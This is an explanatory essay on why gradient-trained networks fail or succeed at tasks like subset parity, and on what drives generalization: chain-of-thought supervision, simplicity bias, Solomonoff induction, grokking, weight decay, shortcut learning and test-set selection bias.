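Researchers studying statistical queries had found a similar limit earlier. In that setting, a learner can query only averages, not individual examples. It might query how often the third bit is 1 and the answer is yes, and each reply has a small error. Suppose the error can be as large as 0.01. By the same budget, a query whose values lie between −1 and 1 can have a correlation above 0.01 with at most 10,000 parities, so one reply may rule out no more than that. With 64 bits, the learner needs on the order of 10^15 queries. Gradient descent on the average loss also uses only averages, so it has the same limit. Gaussian elimination avoids the limit by using individual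 examples.

The formal proofs depend on assuming that errors in the gradient can be as unhelpful as possible, whereas rounding and sampling errors in a real computer aren't chosen to mislead. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) calls the gradient argument a strong intuition, but shows that gradient descent can learn parities in a reasonable time with small enough batches and carefully prepared starting weights. Nobody trains ordinary networks from such weights, so the result doesn't help explain why training works in practice.

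The argument also assumes that the subset is chosen at random. If the designer knows that every bit counts, as in the earlier 20-bit parity example, they can build that knowledge into the network.

### NP-hardness and codes

Parity is one awkward family of functions. Two older results concern the training of networks more generally, and both are about the worst case.

Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, considered a network with n input bits, two units in the middle and one output unit. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs yes or no depending on whether the total passes a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights get every example in a given list right. A method that always decided this in time bounded by a fixed power of n would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, such as finding the shortest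 round trip through many cities. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

The proof turns a puzzle into a training problem. The puzzle is to split some objects into two groups so that no listed combination falls entirely within one group. Each object gets one input bit. The examples require the answer yes for the input with no 1s, no for each input with a single 1, and yes for each input whose 1s mark a listed combination. A few extra examples force the output unit to answer yes only when both middle units do. Each middle unit can then reject some of the single-object inputs. But if it rejects the input for every object in a listed combination, the weights for those objects add up and it also rejects the whole combination, for which the examples require a yes. So weights that fit the examples exist only if the puzzle has a solution.

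Blum and Rivest point out that examples that are hard for one network may be easy for another. If the output unit computes "exclusive or", for example, the problem can still be NP-complete when inputs take three values. But when inputs are yes-or-no, a single unit can fit any set of examples that such a network can, provided it receives the original inputs and the product of every pair of them. A standard method finds that unit's weights quickly. For 100 inputs, the unit receives 5,050 numbers instead of 100.

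*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, by Kearns and Valiant, uses cryptography to derive a limit on learning that changing the network doesn't get around. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the owner of the private key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore encrypt millions of her own messages and use them as training examples, with each encrypted message as the input and the original as the right answer. A small circuit can compute the decryption function, because the key's owner uses one. If a learning method could find a good program for every such function in a reasonable time, the eavesdropper could read everyone's messages.

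Kearns and Valiant extended this idea to quite simple programs, including logical formulas and shallow circuits of threshold units, which resemble small neural networks. A fast method for learning any of these classes would break RSA, a widely used encryption method. This is true whatever form the learned program takes, and even if it predicts only slightly better than guessing. The conclusion that no such method exists depends on RSA being secure, which nobody has proved.

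These worst-case results rule out, under their assumptions, a fast method that succeeds on every problem in a class, but they don't measure how often hard problems come up. Designers of secret codes try to remove every pattern that would help an eavesdropper, but no one designs photographs or English sentences that way.

### Why ordinary training often succeeds

Extra width can help the search reach a good program. Suppose a unit has a 1% chance of starting with random weights that gradient descent can turn into a useful part of the program. With 10 units, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will work, and with 1,000 it is nearly certain. The solution needs only the units that started well. Extra width doesn't make the parity of many secret bits learnable, because each unit's chance of starting well is too small.

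Many targets also have parts that are useful by themselves. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity of several bits is, up to sign, their product, and compare these targets:

x₁x₂x₃

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

With the plain product, no single bit or pair of bits is correlated with the answer, but with the sum, x₁ is correlated with it from the start. Once the network has a unit that computes x₁, it can find x₁x₂ by multiplying that unit's output by x₂, and then find x₁x₂x₃ the same way. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) named such targets after these steps in *The staircase property*. They proved that a form of gradient-based training that updates the network layer by layer learns these targets in polynomial time, and found in experiments that more standard networks and training learn them too.

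A search that finds 10 bits out of 20 one at a time considers at most 20 + 19 + … + 11 = 155 candidates, while there are 184,756 ways to choose all 10 at once. This resembles the AutoML-Zero run that found a simple linear predictor before a better one. Image recognition may succeed for a similar reason, since edges help a little with recognising shapes and shapes help with recognising objects, but the staircase proof doesn't establish this because it covers functions of random bits, not photographs.

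### Local minima, saddle points and plateaus

A search can stall at a local minimum, at a saddle point, or on a plateau, because the slope is zero or nearly zero in all three places. People often blame a local minimum, where every small change to the weights makes the loss worse although a better point exists farther away. At a saddle point, some small changes raise the loss and others lower it. On a plateau, small changes barely affect the loss.

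A network with two weights shows how a saddle point slows a search. It outputs u × v × x, and the right answer for x = 1 is 1, so the squared loss is (uv − 1)². At u = v = 0, the loss has zero slope in both weights. Raising both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss from 1 to 0.98, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount increases it to about 1.02. If gradient descent starts at u = v = 0.001 with a step size of 0.1, the loss is still above 0.99 after 20 steps but below 0.01 after 45. Someone who stopped the run at step 20 might conclude that the network couldn't learn the task.

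Bad local minima are less likely in large networks, though still possible. A point with zero slope is a local minimum only if the loss doesn't fall in any direction from it, and a network with a billion weights has a great many directions in which the loss could fall. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attributed the failures in their experiments to uninformative gradients, not to local minima or saddle points.

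Minsky had made a similar diagnosis in 1961. He thought that for really difficult problems, finding any significant peak at all was harder than escaping a false one, which many people supposed was the main obstacle to learning by small improvements. He described a "Mesa Phenomenon", in which a small change to a parameter usually makes either no difference to performance or a large one. The space then consists mostly of flat regions, and a search that takes small steps wanders without learning anything. Larger steps might reach another mesa, but the search would no longer be following a slope. Minsky suggested looking for another way to connect the candidates, so that similar ones have similar scores.

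For subset parity, that is what intermediate answers provide.

### Showing the steps

Suppose the secret subset has 32 of 64 bits. There are about 1.8 × 10^18 subsets of this size. Now suppose each example also gives the parity of the first two secret bits, the parity of the next two, and so on, then the parities of pairs of those results, up to the final answer. That makes 31 steps, each combining two earlier values. At each step the search only has to find the right pair of values among at most 4,371, so all 31 steps together involve fewer than 136,000 candidates.

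Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested a related idea on pictures. Each example contained several small images of a line, and the answer was whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. A network trained only on this final answer learned much more slowly than one that was also given the right answer for each image. As the number of images per example grew, the first network stopped making progress, even though it was trained for 20,000 steps and the second for only 2,500.

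In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved that a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, can learn subset parity in a polynomial number of updates if it gets the intermediate answers. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. The transformer easily learned the 32-bit task with intermediate answers, but had learned nothing after more than 2 million steps without them.

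Their proof extends to every function that a reasonably small circuit can compute, if the examples include the result of every gate. This covers the decryption functions of Kearns and Valiant, but an eavesdropper doesn't have these results. Somebody has to know a working program to write down its steps, so this kind of supervision helps a search find a program that people already have or can at least demonstrate.

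In language models, such written steps are called a chain of thought. Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn subset parity from them in a single gradient update, given somewhat more than n² examples. Their network has the parity of two values built in and only has to learn which two positions to combine, which makes the result less surprising. They also trained it with ordinary small updates on 100,000 examples of 64 bits. With a secret subset of 32 bits and 350 passes through the data, training on the final answer alone failed. Training on the intermediate answers worked if the network received the correct earlier steps while it learned the later ones. When it had to continue from its own early steps, errors built up and its final answers never did better than guessing, unless a filter blocked later steps until the earlier ones were working.

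The steps should also come in a consistent order. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) trained transformers on the parity of up to 90 secret bits out of 100. The number of examples needed for 95% accuracy hardly depended on how many bits were secret when every example combined them in the same order, but grew roughly in proportion to the number of secret bits when each example used a random order.

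A curriculum can be combined with a chain. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), a small transformer learned the parity of 10 secret bits out of 20 in up to 20 phases of up to 15,000 steps each. Only the first bit varied in the first phase, the first two in the second, and so on. When the chain also grew with each phase, accuracy averaged over 20 random starts stayed nearly perfect throughout. With the same curriculum and no chain, accuracy got steadily worse as more secret bits began to vary.

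### When worked examples are rare

Many answers on the web appear without their working. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) imitated this by training a transformer to compute the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training sequences gave the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the final answer. After 50,000 steps of 256 sequences each, 12.8 million in total, the transformer still did no better than guessing when it always chose its most likely next token.

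Yet the model had learned the method. When the team sampled tokens at random from its probabilities, it wrote out the steps a quarter of the time and got those answers right. It guessed the rest of the time, and its overall accuracy was 62.5%.

When the model always chose the most likely token, it never showed its work because stopping after the first bit was more likely than continuing. Suppose a share p of the sequences contain the steps. The first step is always the first bit, so the model writes that bit. Every sequence with steps begins this way, and so do half of those with only an answer, because the answer equals the first bit half the time. The odds of continuing rather than stopping are p to (1 − p)/2, so continuing is more likely only if p is above 1/3. Tsilivis and colleagues found the switch from stopping to continuing at about this value in their experiments.

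Reinforcement learning fixed the problem quickly. Answers with steps are always right, and answers without them are right half the time, so keeping only correct answers doubles the odds of writing steps. One round would raise the share of answers with steps from 25% to 40%, which is above the threshold. In the experiments, the model went from guessing to 100% accuracy after training on very few additional sequences, though starting reinforcement learning too early could make it fail. Rewarding only the final answer was enough because pretraining had already made successes common.

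### Telling a plateau from other failures

If accuracy stays at the level of guessing during training, the search may be on a plateau, the model may be too small, or the space may contain no program that computes the target. A larger model helps in the second case but may waste money in the other two.

A quick way to test for this problem is to shrink the task. The transformers of Tsilivis and colleagues failed to learn the parity of 50 bits but eventually learned it for 11 or 12 bits from the same kind of data, and the team concluded that the longer task needed too many examples, not a bigger model. A developer can also train on several small sizes to measure how fast training time grows. If 10 bits take 1,000 steps and 12 bits take 4,000, the time doubles with each bit, and 30 bits would take about a billion steps. Training longer might then work at 15 bits but not at 30. The accuracy curve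 gives little warning of whether a run will succeed, since Wies and colleagues saw accuracy jump to almost perfect soon after it first rose above guessing.

A model that is too small often learns part of the task. Its loss falls and then levels off, and a wider model levels off at a lower loss. To check whether a model has learned anything, the developer can train a copy on the same inputs with the answers shuffled. If both models do equally badly on new examples, the real answers haven't yet helped the search.

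The most direct way to show that a program is in the space is to set the network's weights by hand. For the parity of 20 bits, a developer can do this with the 38-unit network and confirm that its loss is close to zero. If training from those weights keeps the loss low, but training from random weights never lowers it, the network is large enough and the problem is that the search doesn't reach the program. For most real tasks nobody can set the weights by hand, so the developer has to try intermediate steps instead.

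Success with a chain of thought doesn't prove that the model could answer without one. Each written step gives a transformer another pass through all its layers, so the chain enlarges the set of functions it can compute. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Ceiling of a Task* with lists of rearrangements of five objects, where the answer is the result of doing them all in order. For long lists, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do better in one pass than guessing among the 60 possible answers, assuming a widely believed conjecture about circuits. Small transformers trained with a chain solved every length tested, from 8 to 128. Those trained without one failed beyond a certain length, which increased with the number of layers. That dependence on depth suggests that the program needed for longer lists was outside the space being searched. By contrast, even a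 shallow transformer can in principle compute parity for any number of bits.

The developer can then try removing the written steps gradually. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) replaces them with blank tokens one stage at a time, so the network has to do more of the computation between its layers. In the parity experiments, this took four stages of 500 training steps each. If a model still answers correctly after the last written step is gone, the space contained a program that doesn't need them, and direct training had failed to find it.

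Sometimes the inputs don't contain enough information to determine the answer. If one of the secret bits is missing from the data, each remaining input is equally likely to have the answer yes or no. No program can beat guessing, and the training curve looks the same as it does when the search is stuck on a plateau. With parity, Gaussian elimination reveals the mistake, because the equations contradict each other after slightly more than n examples. With other data, the developer can look for identical inputs with different answers, or ask an expert whether a few of the inputs contain enough information to answer the question.

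## Which program the search returns when many score equally well

A search can reach a perfect score and still return a useless program. If a developer has the right yes-or-no answers for 1,500 of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, 2^1,047,076 functions fit every example, all with the same loss. How well the returned program does on new strings depends on which of these functions the search tends to find.

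### No free lunch

Each function that fits the 1,500 examples has a partner that gives the same answers on those examples and the opposite answer on every other string. A learner gets the same examples whichever of the two is the target, so it returns the same program. If that program is right on 70% of the unseen strings for one function, it is right on 30% for the partner. Its accuracy on unseen strings therefore averages 50% over each pair, and over all the fitting functions.

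This is a simple "no free lunch" theorem, and it holds for every learner that works only from the examples. Results far from 50% are also extremely rare. Any given learner would get 51% or more of the unseen strings right for fewer than one in 10^90 of the fitting functions.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example with the numbers 0 to 18, where arithmetic starts again from 0 after 18. An unknown function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. What does it do to 0? Most people would guess that it returns its input, so the answer is 0. But the rule

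x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

also fits, and it turns 0 into 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and each of the 19 possible answers for 0 has an equal share of them.

The first guess is one of 361 straight-line rules, of the form ax + b, and the second is one of 361 rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. It would be quite a coincidence if a rule from so small a set fitted by luck, but this applies equally to both sets, so it gives no reason to prefer the first guess. The second set looks contrived only to someone who already prefers straight lines.

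Past experience doesn't remove the difficulty. Even if straight lines worked well on earlier problems, predicting which kind of function comes next is also a learning problem, and the same count applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of evolution, in which each creature computes some function and dies when it gets an answer wrong. If all functions are equally common at the start, the creatures that survive three days have only a one in 19 chance of surviving the fourth.

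So a learner needs a preference that it didn't get from the data and that matches the world. The earlier result that 1,500 examples are enough for programs of at most 100 bits is consistent with this, since it assumes that a program that short computes the right function. The theorem gives all functions equal weight, so it doesn't rule out a learner doing well in a world where simple rules are common.

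### Networks that memorize random labels

Classical learning theory suggested that trained networks generalize because something limits the functions they can fit, such as the network's size or weight decay. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs used in the AutoML-Zero experiments. They gave the pictures random labels, so a ship might be labeled a frog, and trained image networks on them. The networks memorized the random labels, which didn't take much longer than fitting the real ones.

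When pictures are given one of ten labels at random, no program can do better than chance, or one in ten, on new pictures. The same kind of network does well on new pictures after training on the real labels. Its space of possible programs must therefore contain both programs that do well on new pictures and programs that don't, and training can find either. Experiments also showed that networks could generalize without weight decay and the other usual forms of regularization. *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) says these results sharpened the question of why networks generalize on real data at all.

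### Drawing the weights at random

One answer is that some functions take up much more of the space of weights than others. The small network with one adjustable weight w is an example. If an output above 0.5 counts as yes, the network computes "or" when w is above −1.5 and "exclusive or" when w is below −1.5. Although these are the only two functions, drawing w at random between −3 and 3 gives "or" 75% of the time.

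Valle Pérez and colleagues call the correspondence between weights and functions the parameter-function map. They studied it in a network with seven input bits, two layers of 40 units and a yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128 possible functions, and the network can compute nearly all of them. Without training the network, they sampled up to 10 billion random settings of its weights and recorded which function each one computed.

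If all the functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one of them twice would be less than one in 10^18. Instead, some came up again and again. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to

1 / (89 × r)

which is about 1.1% for the most common function and one in 89,000 for the thousandth. If the formula holds far beyond the functions that appeared in the sample, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

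The common functions were also simple. The team wrote each function as a list of its 128 answers and measured how well the list compressed, using a method based on finding repeated stretches. All the common functions compressed well. Other measures of simplicity, such as the length of the shortest logical expression for the function, gave similar results.

There is a general reason why common functions have to be simple. At most a million functions can each have a probability of one in a million or more. To identify one of them, it is enough to describe the network, list the functions from the most common to the least, and give a position in the list, which takes about 20 bits. A function that needs a much longer description must therefore be rarer. Valle Pérez and colleagues use this bound, from earlier work, in the form

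P(f) ≤ 2^(−a × K(f) + b)

where P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f, K(f) is its measured complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound doesn't guarantee that any function is common. The evidence for that comes from the experiment.

Suppose now that training worked like drawing weights at random until they fit all m examples. Let P(U) be the probability that a single draw fits them. A theorem then limits the average error rate e on new inputs, except with probability d:

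−ln(1 − e) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/d)) / (m − 1)

If random weights compute the right function with probability 2^−100, then P(U) is at least 2^−100. With 1,500 examples and d = 0.01, the average error is then at most about 5%. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so the guarantee can be useful even for a huge network, as long as random weights are likely enough to compute the right function.

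Real training doesn't draw weights at random. Finding a function with probability 2^−100 that way would take about 10^30 draws. The team assumes that gradient descent picks among weights that fit the data in roughly the same proportions as random draws would. As support, they cite experiments in which different training methods generalized similarly, often within a few percentage points of each other. But the proportions can be changed. Another team added training data designed to mislead a standard network and raised its error on new examples from a few percent to nearly 100%.

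Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, reports that Chris Mingard and colleagues, including Louis, again found probabilities that followed 2^(−K(f)) in 2025, and that the way they drew the weights made little difference. This preference for simple functions roughly cancels the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. There are about 2^100 functions with a complexity of 100 bits and 2^20 with a complexity of 20 bits, but if each has probability 2^(−K), the two groups are about equally likely as a whole. Without the preference, nearly every draw would give a function with no pattern.

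These measurements come mainly from functions of seven bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar relation in a larger image network, using its answers on 1,000 photographs. They also found that the seven-bit network generalized badly when they trained it on complicated target functions, a weakness of the kind the no-free-lunch theorem requires.

### Solomonoff's preference for short programs

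Ray Solomonoff proposed a preference of this kind for programs themselves in 1964. Imagine feeding a computer a program written by tossing a coin for each bit. Any particular program of l bits then has probability 2^(−l). Let M(x) be the probability that the computer's output begins with the string x. After seeing x, Solomonoff induction predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability

M(x followed by 1) / M(x)

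Suppose only two programs fit the bits seen so far. One is 20 bits long and predicts 0 next, while the other is 30 bits long and predicts 1. The combined prediction then favours 0 by 1,024 to 1. Longer programs keep some weight, so the method can still switch to the 30-bit program if the next bit is 1.

If a program of 100 bits produces the whole sequence, M gives every stretch of it a probability of at least 2^−100, so the total loss is at most 100 bits, however long the sequence is. The method loses at least one bit each time it gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 100 times.

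No computer can make these predictions exactly. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a program could compute the predictions of a method that eventually learns every computable sequence. A second program could then run the first at each step and output whichever bit was assigned a lower probability (or either bit, in a tie). Its output would be a computable sequence that the method never learns, which is a contradiction.

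One can approximate M by running more and more programs for longer and longer. But some programs run for a very long time before they output their next bit, and others never do, so nobody can tell in general how close the approximation is. Even a version limited to short programs takes as much computation as Levin search. If neural networks do something similar, they must do it with much less computation.

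### How a network learned to add on a circle

A small transformer trained on modular addition is the best-studied case of a search that moves from one program that fits the training data to another. The task is to add two numbers from 0 to 112, starting again from 0 after 112, so that 60 + 70 gives 17. The network trains on about 3,830 (30%) of the 12,769 possible pairs and is tested on the rest.

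At first, the network learns every training pair but is right on the others only one time in 113, no better than guessing. It seems to have stored the answers as a table. If training continues on the same pairs, accuracy on the other pairs eventually climbs from chance to nearly 100% within a few thousand steps. Power and colleagues reported this delayed generalization in 2022 and named it "grokking".

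Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out from the weights how the trained network adds. It places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On an ordinary clock face, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The sum is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. With 113 numbers, neighbours on the circle are about 3.2° apart. To add a and b, the network does three things:

1. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of k × 360°/113 times the number, for a few different whole numbers k.
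2. It combines these values using rules such as cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B, which gives the cosine and sine of the combined angle.
3. It scores every possible answer c by adding up cos(k × (a + b − c) × 360°/113) over the different values of k, and chooses the answer with the highest score.

Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. If k were always 1, the next number would score 0.998, and a tiny error could change the result. But at k = 40, the next number's cosine is −0.61. Using several values of k therefore makes the right answer score clearly higher than the others.

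The circular pattern builds up in the weights during training, around the time the network begins to generalize, and is absent while the network is memorizing. Researchers have checked the explanation by deleting parts of the calculation and seeing what happens to the answers. Each training example was only a pair of numbers and their sum, with no reference to circles or cosines.

### What weight decay adds

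The loss on the training pairs was already close to zero before the network generalized, so a better fit can't explain why it changed. Weight decay can, because it keeps shrinking the weights even when there is almost nothing left to correct. In its simplest form, it makes the search minimize

loss + λ × the sum of all squared weights

where λ sets how strongly the search favours small weights. Among programs that fit equally well, it prefers the one with the smallest sum.

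The parity of 20 bits shows how large the difference can be. A table of 1,500 examples needs about 750 units, one for each string with the answer yes. Each unit has 20 input weights of size 1 and an output weight of 1, so the squared weights add up to about 15,750 (leaving out the constants). For the chain of 19 "exclusive or" gates, the sum is 171. Adding examples makes the table larger but doesn't change the size of the chain.

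*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) cites experiments in which weight decay alone made a network generalize after it had memorized all its training data. One proposed explanation is that the weights drift through settings that all fit the examples, towards settings where the weights are smaller overall. In modular addition, they end up implementing the trigonometric method.

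Weight decay can't be the whole explanation for larger networks, because Zhang's team saw them generalize without it. But Musat points out that other features of training also tend to keep weights small, so a preference for small weights could still contribute.

### Is training a search for short programs?

Advocates of the strong claim in the opening section, that deep learning finds short algorithms built from reusable parts, regard modular addition as direct evidence. They also point to InceptionV1, a network trained on more than a million labelled photographs, which Olah and colleagues examined in 2020. Its early units respond to edges and simple textures, and later units combine these into parts of objects. One unit that responds to dog heads draws on units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The same edge detectors help the network recognise wheels, faces and buildings.

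This kind of reuse makes a program shorter than a table. It would also explain how networks can learn from photographs even though the examples cover only a tiny fraction of the possible images. But these cases are a biased sample, because researchers can recognise a tidy algorithm in the weights and might miss a messy one.

The advocates leave two problems open. The first is how to define the program that a set of weights contains. One can count the instructions in a Python program, but a network has only numbers, so without a definition researchers can only tell whether training has found a short program by analyzing the network by hand.

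The second is to explain how gradient descent finds such programs when it uses only the slope at its current position. Drawing weights at random shows which functions take up a lot of space, but not how training so quickly reaches a function that a random draw would produce with probability 2^−100. Parity shows that training sometimes can't find a simple program. A short chain of gates computes parity, but the slope gives almost no guidance towards it. So training doesn't always return the shortest program that fits. At most, it favours simple programs among those it can reach through useful intermediate steps.

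### Small weights and short programs

Musat's own result bears on the first problem. It concerns transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and have an unlimited working memory, so they can run any program. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed small number δ. For a function f, let K(f) be the length in bits of its shortest program. Musat proves that, as K(f) grows, the smallest possible sum of squared weights for a network that computes f approaches

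δ² × K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The proof goes in both directions. If a network has N nonzero weights, a program can simulate it by listing them. Each weight takes a fixed number of bits for its value and about log₂ N bits for its position, so the list takes roughly N × log₂ N bits. Conversely, Musat shows how to store a program in the positions of the weights. For example, a program of a million bits would need about 50,000 weights of size δ, if the formula is already accurate at that length.

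For these networks, making the weights as small as possible amounts to finding the shortest program. If weight decay has the right strength, the network with the best total score compresses the data about as well as the best single program under Solomonoff's preference.

The theorem doesn't establish whether training finds that network. The smallest weights are a global optimum, and gradient descent usually stops somewhere else. Musat's preliminary work suggests that the usual ways of drawing weights at random don't reproduce Solomonoff's preference across all functions. Arthur Jacot has proved a related result for ordinary layered networks, which connects a measure of the weights to the size of the smallest circuit. Ebtekar and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether practical training minimizes that measure.

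### Short in which language?

In Python, modular addition is "(a + b) % 113", which is much shorter than a program that uses cosines and sines. But for a network built from multiplications and sums, the method with cosines and sines may well be easier. So even in the best case for the strong claim, the program is short only in a language that suits the network.

Sterkenburg's main objection is of this kind. Any set of probabilities corresponds to some code in which likely things have short descriptions, so every predictor is biased toward simplicity in some language. Solomonoff's theory limits the choice to languages that can express every program. For any string, the shortest programs that produce it in two such languages differ in length by at most a constant that depends only on the languages. But, as with Legg and Hutter's measure, someone who picks the languages can make the difference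 as large as they like for a given string.

He concludes that saying deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction means very little. For any learning method that a computer can run, someone could design a language that makes the method count as an approximation. He accepts Mingard's interesting experimental finding that certain networks favour functions that a popular type of compression handles well, but he would treat this as one particular bias and ask which kinds of data it suits.

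Ebtekar and colleagues answer that the choice of language isn't arbitrary for a learner in a particular situation. They measure a program's length given everything the learner can look up, including software, data and trained models. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but three words are enough to specify it to someone who can find a copy. The researchers prove that another predictor can substantially beat this version of Solomonoff induction only if its code contains information about the data that the learner lacked.

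This is a good reason for an ideal learner to use one language rather than another. It doesn't answer Sterkenburg's objection to the claim about networks, because nobody chose the language that random weights embody, and that language has to be found by experiment. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't yet known whether networks favour all short programs.

### Language models and Solomonoff induction

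Wan and Mei have argued that training a language model to predict the next token approximates Solomonoff induction. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) disagree in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, pointing out that the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones, regardless of program length.

The argument is correct, but it applies only to the loss. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network can learn algorithms, and that its design or some other part of the system could favor short ones. The strong claim could therefore still be true, because it has always depended on a source of simplicity other than the loss.

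Wan and Mei's proof turns a trained model into a family of programs that reproduce a text. The better the model predicts the text, the shorter these programs are, and the more they contribute to Solomonoff's M. But Zenil and colleagues point out that M also includes all the other programs that reproduce the text. A growing contribution from one family doesn't show that the rest are negligible, and a later version of Wan and Mei's work explicitly assumes that they are.

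Zenil and colleagues also tested how well 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion weights, could continue sequences of digits produced by short programs. They compared the models with a predictor that only counts how often each digit has come up. A mixture of programs that gives this predictor a weight of 0.10 can fall behind it by at most log₂(10), or 3.3 bits. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the predictor, the median was 36.5 bits behind and the worst was 128.

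The limit of 3.3 bits depends on the chosen weight, and with a weight of 0.001 it would be about 10 bits. Over 256 digits, the three best models levelled off between 7 and 13 bits behind, as a mixture with a smaller weight would, while others kept falling further behind. So most of these models clearly don't predict like such a mixture. However, this only tests how finished models continue a new sequence, and a training process that favours short programs could still produce a model that continues new sequences badly.

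In another experiment, the team used 48 hidden rules for generating bits, taken from a list of 11,250. Each predictor saw 16 bits and had to predict the next 64. A small transformer trained only on those 16 bits got 54% right. A predictor that searched the list and gave shorter rules more weight got 65%, but one that gave equal weight to all the rules that fit the 16 bits got 75%. A transformer trained on 16 bits isn't a good proxy for a large language model, but the comparison between the other two predictors suggests that having the right list helped more than preferring short rules.

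### When the simpler program is a shortcut

A preference for simple programs can also lead a search to the wrong one. In the earlier case where every example of 20-bit parity begins with a 0, the parity of the last 19 bits also fits the examples. It needs one fewer gate than the parity of all 20, but it is wrong on every string that begins with a 1.

Networks trained on photographs have the same problem. In a well-known test, a network has to tell water birds from land birds, and most of the water birds in the training pictures are in front of water. Recognising water is easier than recognising a bird's beak or feet, so the network may learn to classify the background. It then fails on a duck in a field. Researchers call such a program a shortcut.

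Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will take one. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of program p with N examples is

length of p + N × average loss of p per example

A simple shortcut wins when N is small, because program length matters most then. As N grows, a longer program becomes worthwhile if it predicts better. The example below uses made-up numbers, and its last column leaves out the loss that no program can avoid.

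| Program | Length in bits | Extra loss per picture in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the background | 100 | 0.30 |
| Looks at the bird | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| Looks at the bird and at signs of where someone took the picture | 5,000 | 0.02 |

The second program is 900 bits longer than the first but saves 0.2 bits per picture, so it overtakes the first at 4,500 pictures. The third overtakes the second at 50,000. The third predicts best on pictures from the same places, but it may fail in new places because it relies on what is typical of each place it was trained on. In this example, the network would learn the second program, which is the most reliable, only with between 4,500 and 50,000 pictures, so adding pictures from the same places would at first make the network more reliable and later make it less so.

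The team tested the theory by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5. The colour of the digit was an easy but unreliable clue. A small pattern at the edge of the picture was more accurate, but the network had to memorize many such patterns to use it. The researchers report that trained networks switched clues in the order the theory predicts. They estimated the length of each program for the particular learner, so the theory doesn't depend on a universal measure of simplicity. However, the pictures were partly artificial, and the available clues are much harder to list in ordinary photographs.

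If every water bird in the collection is in front of water, the shortcut can fit as well as the better program, and it keeps its 900-bit advantage however many such pictures the developer adds. But if the shortcut loses 5 extra bits on each water bird photographed on land, 180 of those pictures would cancel the advantage.

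## Checking what the search has found

A network that relies on the water in a picture and one that relies on the bird can have the same loss on every training picture, so the developer needs another way to find out which one the search found. The easiest check is to test the network on new examples from the same source. Developers can get stronger evidence by testing it under different conditions, by examining what it has learned or, if they can state the task exactly, by proving that it does the task.

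### Fresh test data

Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidate programs, and every one of them solves half of all problems of a certain kind. The developer tests each candidate on the same number of problems, 400, and their errors are independent. A candidate typically gets 200 right, give or take 10, so the standard deviation of its score is 2.5 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. On average, the best candidate therefore scores about

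50% + 3.24 × 2.5% = 58%

although it is no better than the other 999.

An ordinary significance test wouldn't reveal this. A single candidate with a true success rate of 50% scores 58% or more in only about one in 1,200 tests, so the winner's score looks like strong evidence. But with 1,000 such candidates, the chance that at least one scores that high is about 56%.

Testing the winner on 400 new problems corrects this error. Its luck on the first test doesn't affect the second, so its expected score falls back to 50%. Without a new test, the error grows slowly with the number of candidates, and the best of a million would score about 62%. Longer tests reduce the error. With 40,000 problems per candidate, the best of 1,000 would score about 50.8%.

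In a real search, some candidates are better than others. Suppose their true success rates also vary around 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The winner then scores about 61.5% on average, while its true success rate is about 55.7%. It is better than the average candidate, but about half of its measured lead is luck.

Like the hidden tests described earlier, the new problems become less reliable with repeated use. If the developer repeats the whole search 20 times, tests every winner on the same 400 new problems and keeps the best, luck can again add almost five points to its score.

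The test problems must also be ones the program didn't see in training. Language models train on text from the web, where people post test questions along with answers, translations and discussions. Filters that remove exact copies from the training data miss reworded ones. Suppose 40 of the 400 questions have leaked, and the model has memorized their answers. It gets all 40 right and half of the other 360, so it scores 55% rather than 50%. A longer test doesn't help if the same share of its questions has leaked. Developers can check for leaks by comparing the score with the model's score on questions written after they collected the training data, although the newer questions may be harder or easier.

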